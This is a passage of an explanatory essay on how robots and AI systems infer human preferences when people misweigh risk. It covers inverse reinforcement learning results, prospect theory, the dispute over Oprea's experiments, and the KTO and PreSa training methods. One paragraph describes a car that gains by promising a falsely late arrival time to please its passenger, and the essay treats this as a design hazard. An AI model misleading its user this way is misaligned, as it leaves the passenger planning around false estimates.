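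Every step in that last experiment mixed in more of the correct answer. With real models, a change meant as an improvement can make the estimate worse. This happens when a designer adds a weighting curve without knowing that the passenger learned from experience, as in the example where the estimate fell from 40 to 18.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set a stricter standard. A robot with a wrong model and unlimited data must still learn a reward function that ranks all possible behaviours correctly. This happens only if the person acts exactly as the model would predict for some other reward function with the same ranking. A wrong κ can meet this condition, because it only rescales the inferred rewards and leaves the ranking unchanged. The passenger who overweights a 5% risk doesn't meet it, because they choose like an undistorted passenger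 with a collision cost of 223, who would rank some of the riskier routes differently.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) extended the analysis to errors of different sizes and concluded that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the reward. They also criticized Hong and colleagues for measuring error by the squared distance between reward functions. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 puts the new function very far from the original by this measure, even though no decision changes. Two reward functions with tiny values can also be close together and still lead to opposite actions. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that is zero only when both functions rank all behaviours the same way.

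A mild distortion can have a large effect when collisions are rare. With γ⁻ = 0.95, the weighting curve is almost straight, and the car overestimates the collision cost by 15% when it asks about a 5% risk. When it asks about a one-in-a-million risk, its estimate is twice the true cost. At that risk, the estimate is 72 times the true cost with γ⁻ = 0.69, and about 4,000 times with Prelec's curve and an exponent of 0.65. Neither curve is well supported at such low probabilities, so a designer would do better to ask about larger risks than to rely on a correction.

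A person's answers may not match any reward function under the assumed model, but the learner still returns one. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that, with unlimited data, standard training on comparisons finds the scores whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the real ones, measured by average KL divergence. Each pair of options counts in proportion to how often it appears in the data, so the mix of questions affects which scores the learner finds.

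Suppose the car asks the passenger two questions many times. One offers a 5% chance of a collision or an 8-minute delay, and the other a 50% chance or a 50-minute delay. With κ = 0.1 per minute, the passenger accepts the delay 58% of the time in the first question and 39% in the second. A learner that knows κ but assumes undistorted probabilities infers the following costs:

| Share of questions about the 5% risk | Inferred collision cost (minutes) |
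|---|---|
| 100% | 223 |
| 95% | 112 |
| 50% | 92 |
| 0% | 91 |

Even a few questions about the 50% risk pull the estimate down sharply, because their answers depend much more on the cost. With equal numbers of both questions, the inferred cost is close to the true 100, but the learner predicts that the passenger will accept the 8-minute delay only 42% of the time. So a learner can estimate the reward quite well and still get the majority choice wrong. Checking its predictions separately for each question would reveal this error, which might not show up in its overall accuracy.

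### Separating the cost from the weight

If the car asks only about a 5% risk, it learns only that the passenger will accept 11.14 minutes of delay. A cost of 100 with a weight of 0.111 explains this, but so does a cost of 223 with a weight of 0.05. The car can't find out which pair is right by repeating the question.

Varying the probability helps if the cost of a collision stays the same. A passenger who weighed probabilities correctly would accept a delay ten times as long to avoid a 50% risk as to avoid a 5% risk. This passenger accepts a delay only about four times as long (45.4 minutes compared with 11.1), which suggests a distortion. If the car assumes the 1992 formula, it can infer from the two answers that γ⁻ = 0.69 and the collision cost is 100.

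That result depends on the formula. The more flexible version of Prelec's curve, which Lin and colleagues fitted to people pushing against a robot, has a second parameter for the height of the curve. It fits both answers exactly with any cost from 82 to 130. Asking about a third probability would narrow that range, as would asking about a hypothetical collision that is certain to happen, because certainty has a weight of 1 by definition.

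The passenger might also weigh probabilities correctly but find long delays disproportionately annoying. If the cost of a delay grows with its length to the power of 1.64, and a collision is as bad as a 69-minute delay, this passenger gives almost the same answers to many questions:

| Chance of a collision | Delay accepted with distorted weights | Delay accepted with correct weights and a curved cost of delay |
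|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| 5% | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| 25% | 29.4 | 29.7 |
| 50% | 45.4 | 45.4 |
| 95% | 85.0 | 67.2 |

The two explanations differ clearly only in the last row. A car that asked about many different risks, but none above 50%, could collect hundreds of answers without telling the explanations apart. Another way to distinguish them is to ask about delays alone, for example whether the passenger prefers a sure 20-minute delay or a coin toss between 40 minutes and none. The passenger with the curved cost would strongly prefer the sure delay, while the one with distorted weights would slightly prefer the coin toss.

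All of this assumes that a collision is equally bad on every route. If the routes where a collision is more likely also have faster traffic, collisions there are worse, and the answers again fit more than one explanation.

### Why simplicity is not enough

In these examples, the car's model at least includes the passenger's dislike of collisions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what a learner can infer without assumptions about how people turn their wants into actions.

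They describe a person by a reward function and a planner that turns it into a policy, a rule that gives the person's action in every situation. Any biases belong to the planner. To rule out a lack of data as the cause of the problem, they assume that the learner already knows the person's whole policy and only has to divide it into a planner and a reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that every reward function fits the observed policy, because a planner could ignore the reward and always produce that policy. A passenger who carefully avoids collisions might therefore want them and be very bad at causing them. Acting cautiously doesn't protect the robot either. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the robot does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the worst possible.

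Scientists usually deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates both the planner and the reward function. They then point to three absurd explanations:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner just outputs the policy.
- The person wants to do exactly what the policy prescribes in each situation, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
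- The person wants to avoid doing what the policy prescribes, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

All three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation that fits the person can be. Any planner and reward function that fit the person must contain enough information to compute the policy, and a programmer who has the policy needs only a few more lines to write any of the three.

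Preferring simpler explanations doesn't even let the learner determine whether a person wants something or its opposite. Suppose a sensible planner and a reward function fit the person's behaviour. If we reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner minimize reward instead, the predicted behaviour stays the same and the program is only slightly longer.

This part of the argument holds for any programming language that can express these operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is much longer than the absurd ones. They note that a full account of people's biases needs a lot of detail. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and the planner would have to include the size of each effect. Views about which choices are rational also differ between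 cultures, and sometimes one person's views change over time.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that it can't get these from observation alone. Prospect theory already contains some. In its formulas, a larger reward always has a higher value, and a positive κ makes people more likely to choose options with higher values. Together, these assumptions rule out a passenger who wants collisions but always fails to have them. The designer of the car in the earlier examples had already limited it to explanations in which the passenger dislikes collisions.

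Information other than behaviour might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice has strong cards in a poker game against Bob and stays in. She may want to win money and think that her cards are better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, from his confidence, that his cards are better. Her action fits both explanations, but an observer who could see the steps in her reasoning, and knew what each one meant, could tell whether she calculated the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. Interpreting those steps is much harder for a brain than for a program with labelled variables.

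### How far modest assumptions go

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a few such assumptions are enough in practice. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the learner knows what the person wants in some of the tasks or that the person's planning is close to optimal.

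If the rewards are known for some tasks, the learner can train a neural network on those tasks to imitate the person's planner. It then holds the network fixed and searches for the rewards that best explain the person's behaviour in the remaining tasks. If no rewards are known, the learner first trains the network to imitate an optimal planner, and then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

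The researchers tried both methods on 12 kinds of simulated people in mazes with seven rewarded or penalized squares. Six planned without noise: one was optimal, and the others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or impatient in one of two ways. The other six were noisy versions of the same people. The score was the reward that a robot earned by planning with the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum:

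| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assume the person is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume the person is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, with no such start | 2.6% |

The last row shows the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann described. Without an assumption about the person's competence, the learner found rewards that were almost worthless to the robot. Yet it predicted behaviour better than the other methods here. For the optimal person, it predicted 72.4% of actions in new mazes, compared with 63.6% for the method that started from an optimal planner. Accurate predictions therefore don't show that a robot has learned what someone wants.

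Learning a bias helped most with noisy people who were impatient. The noisily rational model scored about 76% with them, and learning the bias with the help of known rewards raised that to about 99%. The gains were small or absent for noisy people who misjudged probabilities, the bias closest to the distortion in prospect theory. With overconfident people, the noisily rational model scored 84.1% and the two learning methods scored 79.2% and 86.3%. With underconfident people, all three scored between 91% and 93%. A robot could often do well in these mazes by finding the best square, so a misjudged risk may have done less damage than it would on a road.

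The neural network was also an imperfect planner. For the optimal person without noise, Shah and colleagues scored 98.1% with an exact planner and about 87% with the learned ones. They conclude that using a network lost more than learning the bias gained, and suggest a middle ground between flexible learning and known biases. But the exact planner helped only when its assumption about the person was right, and its score fell to 8.7% when the optimal person became noisy.

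Prospect theory is one possible middle ground, because it fixes the form of the distortion and leaves only a few parameters to learn. A car could estimate these from choices with known rewards, for example by asking how much the passenger would pay to avoid a 5% chance of losing $100. If the answer is $11.14 and the passenger's value function is linear over such small amounts, the passenger gives a 5% chance a weight of 0.111. The car can then divide the 11.14-minute delay by this weight and find that the passenger considers a collision as bad as a 100-minute delay.

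This method requires the passenger to weigh a 5% chance of losing money the same way as a 5% chance of a collision. Shah and colleagues make a similar assumption, that people plan the same way across tasks, and acknowledge that it is strong. A passenger is likely to weigh the two risks differently if they read the odds of the bet on a screen but judge the risk of a collision from months of riding in the car without one.

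## Whether a deviation is a mistake or a preference

Suppose a car has separated what its passenger wants from how they weigh risk. The usual route home goes through a tunnel that closes on 1% of trips, causing a 100-minute delay. Another route avoids the tunnel but always takes 3 minutes longer. The passenger knows these figures and prefers the longer route. The car has learned that every minute of delay is equally bad for this passenger, and that a 1% chance of a delay has a weight of 0.04 in their decisions, as the 1992 curve for losses predicts.

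To predict what the passenger would choose, the car should use their decision weight of 0.04. It is less clear whether it should use that weight or the true probability of 1% when it chooses a route for them. With the true probability, the tunnel's average delay is 1 minute and going around adds 3, so the car should take the tunnel. With the passenger's weight, the tunnel counts as a 4-minute delay, so the car should go around. Over 250 trips a year, going around adds 750 minutes, while the tunnel adds about 250.

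### The argument for correcting

A designer who wants the car to use the true 1% could argue as follows:

- The passenger's weight misrepresents the odds, because it treats a 1% chance as if it were 4%.
- After thinking it over, the passenger would want the car to use the true odds.
- The car should follow the preference that the passenger would have after thinking it over, even if they express a different one now.
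- The car can tell how much of the passenger's choice comes from misweighing the odds.

Kahneman and Tversky, who founded prospect theory, also regarded the weights as errors. Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, quotes their remark that such departures from expected utility "must lead to normatively unacceptable consequences". But the weight a person gives an outcome can differ from how likely they believe it is. If the passenger thought the tunnel closed on 4% of trips, the car could show them the records. This passenger already knows the figure is 1%, which doesn't settle how much a rare, long delay should count against a short, certain one.

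Some evidence suggests that people would endorse choosing by the true odds. *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) cites two recent studies in which people approved of the axioms of expected utility but made choices that violated them. However, people can approve of a general rule and still refuse to apply it to a particular case. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people arguments for and against one of these axioms in 1974, few of those whose choices violated it changed their minds.

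Even if the passenger would agree with the designer in a calm moment, they may spend tonight's ride worrying about the tunnel, and the car counts only the minutes, not the worry. Overruling someone also requires stronger evidence than advising them. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) argues that a test for poor choices should above all avoid flagging choices that are fine, especially if someone will use the result to override a choice.

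The car may also have mistaken the passenger's dislike of long delays for a distorted probability. For example, a 100-minute delay might make the passenger miss their child's bedtime.

Economists have nevertheless tried to correct people's answers in this way. Wakker describes a method he published with Han Bleichrodt and Jose Luis Pinto in 2001, which treats probability weighting and loss aversion as errors and removes their effects from people's choices. The aim is to recover values that are a better guide for policy. A car could correct its passenger's answers in the same way, but only if the passenger's extra caution is an error.

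### When extra weight on bad outcomes may be rational

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that it need not be. In her theory, a person has utilities, beliefs about probabilities and also a risk function r, which sets how much a chance of improving on the worst outcome counts. For an option with two possible outcomes, the value is

u(worse) + r(p) × (u(better) − u(worse))

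where p is the probability of the better outcome. With r(p) = p, this is expected utility. A person for whom r(p) is below p gives the worse outcome extra weight while believing the correct probability.

Let the passenger's risk function be r(p) = p⁴. The better outcome, an open tunnel, has a probability of 0.99, so the tunnel route has a value of −100 + 0.99⁴ × 100, or about −3.9. The passenger will therefore go around if that takes 3 minutes longer. Using this risk function is equivalent to judging a route by the expected value of the worst of four independent tries.

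Buchak argues that utilities and probabilities capture how much a person wants each outcome and how likely it is, but not how to trade a better worst case against a better average. Since each choice produces only one of its possible outcomes rather than their average, she thinks a rational person can decide how much the worst case matters to them, much as they decide what they want.

This defends only part of the behaviour that prospect theory describes. If the tunnel closed on half of all trips, a passenger with r(p) = p⁴ would accept 94 extra minutes to avoid it. With the 1992 weights, they would accept only 45, which is less than the average delay of 50. Buchak's formula can also produce the pattern of the 1992 weights if r is suitably S-shaped, but concern for the worst case doesn't explain why someone would be cautious about a 1% risk and willing to gamble on a 50% risk. A car could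 ask about both risks before deciding that its passenger's weights reflect a considered attitude.

One reply from defenders of expected utility is to include whatever the passenger cares about in the outcomes. If sitting in a closed tunnel is frightening, the fear lowers the utility of that outcome, and expected utility then recommends going around without giving the bad outcome extra weight. Buchak's supporters answer that some people are cautious without any such feeling. They add that if theorists may redescribe outcomes freely, expected utility no longer rules anything out.

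Another reply is that people who follow Buchak's theory may not stick to their plans, because the weight they give an outcome depends on what else could happen. A passenger may approve a route before leaving and want to change it once a traffic report rules out some event, even if that event would have been equally bad on both routes. They may also prefer not to hear the report. Buchak responds that people can foresee such changes and plan around them, but a car would have to determine whether to follow the passenger's plan or their later wish.

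Repetition also weakens the case for caution. Over 250 trips, the tunnel closes 2.5 times on average, and about 4.2 times in the worst of four independent years. If the passenger applies r(p) = p⁴ to the whole year, the tunnel counts as about 420 minutes of delay, compared with 750 for going around, so the same attitude to risk now favours the tunnel. In a related objection, Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg argued in 2017 that most of the extra caution disappears when people apply Buchak's rule to everything at stake in their lives instead of to one gamble. A designer who accepts Buchak's theory still has to decide whether the car should apply it to a trip or to a year of commuting.

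### When a loss really feels worse

Loss aversion needs a separate answer because it concerns outcomes as well as probabilities. If being 10 minutes late upsets a passenger more than being 10 minutes early pleases them, their reward function should include that difference, which would remain even if they calculated with the true probabilities.

People may be wrong about how bad a loss will feel. In an experiment that Deborah Kermer and colleagues published in 2006, people expected a gambling loss to affect them more than an equal gain, but when they lost, the loss affected them less than they had predicted. A self-driving car could compare what a passenger says before a trip with how they rate it afterwards, and give losses extra weight only to the extent that the ratings support it.

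A further difficulty is that the promised arrival time sets the reference point, so a car that maximizes felt value has an incentive to promise a later arrival than it expects. Suppose the passenger arrives at 6:05 and counts each minute of lateness 2.25 times as heavily as a minute of earliness. The arrival counts as a loss of 11.25 if the car had promised 6:00, but as a gain of 5 if it had promised 6:10. The passenger may enjoy the surprise, but they will plan their evening around a false estimate. A designer could avoid this by requiring accurate estimates and letting loss aversion affect only the choice of route.

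### Prospect theory without risk

Oprea tested whether the usual patterns depend on risk at all. Participants saw 100 boxes, for example 90 that held $25 and 10 that were empty. In the lottery version, they received the contents of one box drawn at random. In another version, which Oprea calls a mirror, they received the average of all 100 boxes, which in this example is $22.50 for certain. Participants chose between each set of boxes and a series of plain dollar amounts, which showed how much they valued the set.

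A mirror has only one correct value, whatever the participant's attitude to risk. Yet participants overvalued mirrors when few boxes held money and undervalued them when most did. They made the opposite errors when the boxes held losses. In the main experiment, with 184 people recruited online, this fourfold pattern was 97% as strong for mirrors as for lotteries.

Apparent loss aversion was 80% as strong for mirrors as for lotteries. A mirror with 50 boxes of $12 and 50 boxes of minus $10 pays $1 for certain, but on average participants wanted more than $12 in the good boxes before they would accept. Both patterns were weaker among university students who could earn five times as much, at 82% and 54% of their strength for lotteries.

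People who made larger errors with mirrors also valued lotteries further from their expected reward (the correlation was 0.62), and 75% said they had used the same or mostly similar strategies for both. Oprea concludes that much of what looks like an attitude to risk comes from shortcuts people use when an option is hard to evaluate. On this view, the passenger's weight of 0.04 is weak evidence of what they want, and policymakers shouldn't treat such weights as part of a person's welfare. He claims only that people's valuations of lotteries don't reliably reveal their real attitudes to risk, not that they have none.

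### The dispute over the mirrors

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions Under Risk Are Decisions Under Complexity: Comment*, reanalysed the data and attributed the original result to a confusing design. Three quarters of the participants made at least one mistake on the comprehension questions. The rest mostly valued mirrors correctly but still valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

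Simonsohn's summary of the critique on the research blog Data Colada reports that 21% of participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance. The figure was about 3% in earlier studies. Careless answers can also look like probability weighting. A mirror with 10 boxes of $25 is worth $2.50, so a number picked at random between $0 and $25 will be too high 90% of the time. With 90 such boxes, it will be too low just as often.

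Oprea (2025) objects in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that the critics' result depends on medians. Among participants who made no comprehension mistakes, mean valuations of mirrors still departed from the correct values in the direction of prospect theory, and about 75% of individual errors were in that direction. Their valuations of mirrors and lotteries also remained correlated. He adds that the comprehension questions were meant to teach the rules, and that mistakes fell sharply as participants received corrections.

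The reply shows that some people made these errors even after answering every question correctly. It doesn't show that the typical person did, which matters for a car with one passenger. The 75% figure is also weak evidence for a shared shortcut, because random answers would lean the same way. Oprea's explanation allows for more of this noise than the dispute suggests, because he counts hasty and inconsistent answers as responses to complexity. The critics mainly object that his experiments produced much more noise than earlier ones did.

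Wakker accepts that the patterns can occur without risk but thinks this supports prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky based the theory on general principles of perception and never limited those principles to gambles. Complexity would then help explain probability weighting rather than replace it. Wakker and Oprea both regard the distortions as errors, so they agree on the question that matters for the car.

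Newer experiments weaken that conclusion. Bernheim and colleagues collected over 74,000 decisions from more than 4,000 people and took steps to make clear when a task involved no risk. They examined caution about small stakes and the common-ratio effect (the switch in the original 3,000/4,000 questions). Both patterns were strong in risky choices but much weaker in the matching tasks without risk once people understood those tasks. So the resemblance Oprea found seems to depend heavily on confusion, at least for these two patterns.

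This doesn't prove that the risky choices were sound. Comprehension checks also missed many clearly wrong choices in the risk-free tasks, and they may miss just as many in the risky ones. Bernheim and colleagues doubt that evidence could ever prove that someone has the wrong goal if they understand their options and choose well among them. If the passenger understands the risk of the tunnel and still goes around it, an experiment can't settle whether they ought to care less about the worst case.

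### What the car can do

The right route depends on why the passenger gives the 1% chance so much weight:

| Reason for the passenger's choice | What the car should do |
|---|---|
| They think the tunnel closes on 4% of trips | Show them the records, then use the tunnel if they agree |
| They found the routes hard to compare and used a shortcut | Simplify the comparison, then use the tunnel if they agree |
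| They understand the comparison and want protection from the worst case | Go around |
| One 100-minute delay is worse for them than 300 separate minutes | Go around, and raise the cost of long delays in the reward function |

To simplify the comparison, the car could tell the passenger that they will lose about 250 minutes this year by taking the tunnel and 750 by going around. If the passenger switches, they may have corrected a mistake, but the car has also replaced a question about tonight with one about a whole year. If they don't switch, they may still have struggled to connect the numbers with what they want. Oprea notes little evidence that telling people the average payoff changes how they value lotteries.

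Asking how confident the passenger feels also won't show whether the choice was a mistake. Bernheim and colleagues found that people often report low confidence because they don't know how a gamble will turn out, or because they like both options about equally, even when they don't think they have chosen badly.

Until the car knows more, going around is a reasonable default for this passenger. Going around by mistake adds an average of 2 minutes to a trip, whereas using the tunnel by mistake exposes the passenger to a risk they had asked to avoid. The default would be harder to defend if the detour took half an hour, or if it put pedestrians at greater risk, since the passenger's attitude to delays doesn't justify endangering other people.

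### Building the curve into training

Developers can also use prospect theory to shape how an AI system learns, without estimating anyone's undistorted values. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) does this for language models with a method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. The method trains a model on answers that people have labelled desirable or undesirable, so it doesn't need pairs of answers to the same prompt.

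The method compares the model in training, π, with a fixed reference model, usually a copy from before this stage of training. For a prompt x and an answer y, it calculates

r(x, y) = ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

which is positive if the answer has become more likely. The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the answers that the model in training would give, also known as the KL divergence between the two models. The value of the answer is then

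v(x, y) = λ_D × σ(β(r(x, y) − z₀)) if the answer is desirable

v(x, y) = λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r(x, y))) if it is undesirable

Here σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)), an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and β sets how quickly it flattens. The training loss is the average of λ_D − v over the desirable answers and λ_U − v over the undesirable ones. Suppose r is 10, z₀ is 2, β is 0.1 and both λs are 1. A desirable answer has a value of σ(0.8) = 0.69 and a loss of 0.31. An undesirable answer with the same r has a loss of 0.69, which training reduces by making the answer less likely.

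The method keeps a reference point and a curve that flattens on both sides of it, but it departs from the 1992 theory in several ways:

- It has no probability weighting, because people never see the full range of answers that a model might give.
- The S-shaped curve replaces the power function, which made training numerically unstable, and so the kink at the reference point disappears.
- Each λ depends on an answer's label and not on whether r is above or below the reference point. Both are 1 by default, which means no loss aversion.
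- The curve applies to a change in the model's probabilities, whereas in prospect theory it applies to something a person gains or loses.

Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving desirable answers up to 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones, the opposite of human loss aversion. They suggest the reverse for tasks such as preventing toxic answers, where avoiding harm matters more.

The method worked well. For models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, it matched or exceeded direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs. It still outperformed that method on one 7-billion-parameter model after the researchers discarded 90% of the desirable answers. They also changed parts of the loss function and tested the resulting models on mathematics problems and on a mixed set of difficult reasoning tasks:

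| Training method | Mathematics | Mixed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimization | 40.0% | 44.1% |
| Kahneman-Tversky Optimization | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Without the reference point | 49.5% | 49.0% |
| With a straight line instead of the S-shaped curve | 42.0% | 6.1% |
| With undesirable answers counting twice as much (λ_D = 0.5) | 47.0% | 30.5% |
| With desirable answers counting twice as much (λ_D = 2) | 43.0% | 45.3% |

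The reference point and the curve clearly help. But the version with λ_D = 0.5, which comes closest to the loss aversion that psychologists measure, did much worse than the version without loss aversion, so the benefit probably doesn't come from imitating people. Ethayarajh and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. The curve is nearly flat far from the reference point, so answers there hardly affect training. This can help because many of those answers may be mislabeled, but the method can also ignore correct examples that are hard to learn.

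### The same idea in robot control

*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) adapts this approach to robots, which have to choose a long series of actions instead of one answer. Its method, PreSa, learns from recorded stretches of behaviour. People say which of two stretches does the task better and label each one safe or unsafe.

The score of a stretch is the sum, over its steps, of β times the logarithm of how much more likely the robot's new policy is to take the recorded action than the reference policy. Later steps count slightly less. With z as the average score in the data, the safety loss is

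λ_s × average of [1 − σ(score − z)] over safe stretches + λ_u × average of [1 − σ(z − score)] over unsafe stretches

This has the same form as the loss for language models. Minimizing it makes actions in safe stretches more likely and those in unsafe stretches less likely. PreSa then turns safety into a constraint. It treats each σ term as the probability that the policy assigns to the correct label, and requires these probabilities to average at least a set level, such as 0.95, while the policy learns from the comparisons. If the average is too low, training automatically gives safety more weight.

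Gong and colleagues tested PreSa on 17 simulated tasks, using labels generated from the simulators' own rewards and costs. PreSa exceeded the safety limit on three of them. A rival method that first learns separate models of reward and cost exceeded it on at least 12, though it usually earned more reward. The required level controls this trade-off. In a task where a ball has to run without breaking the safety rules, raising the level from 0.55 to 0.95 cut the cost from 1.94 to 0.09 times the limit, but also cut the reward from 0.35 to 0.19.

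People also provided labels for two simulated driving tasks, an intersection and a U-turn. Human judges rated 85% of PreSa's drives as safe, compared with 63% for the rival method. A policy trained only on people's overall preferences reached 77%. Asking about safety separately therefore seems to help, although the judges saw only a small number of drives.

Gong and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, a policy's average safety score on the recorded stretches will be close to its score on new stretches from the same source. They present this as assurance that the policy will stay safe in use. But a robot acting on its new policy may enter situations that the recordings seldom contain, and the proof doesn't cover those.

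PreSa does not estimate how its users weigh probabilities or how much more they mind losses than gains. The designer sets the ratio of λ_s to λ_u, taking into account how many safe and unsafe stretches the data contain. If passengers labelled trips through the tunnel by how they turned out, about 99% would count as acceptable and 1% as unacceptable. The designer's settings would then determine how much that 1% affected the car's choice of route, regardless of whether the passenger thinks it should count as 1% or 4%.
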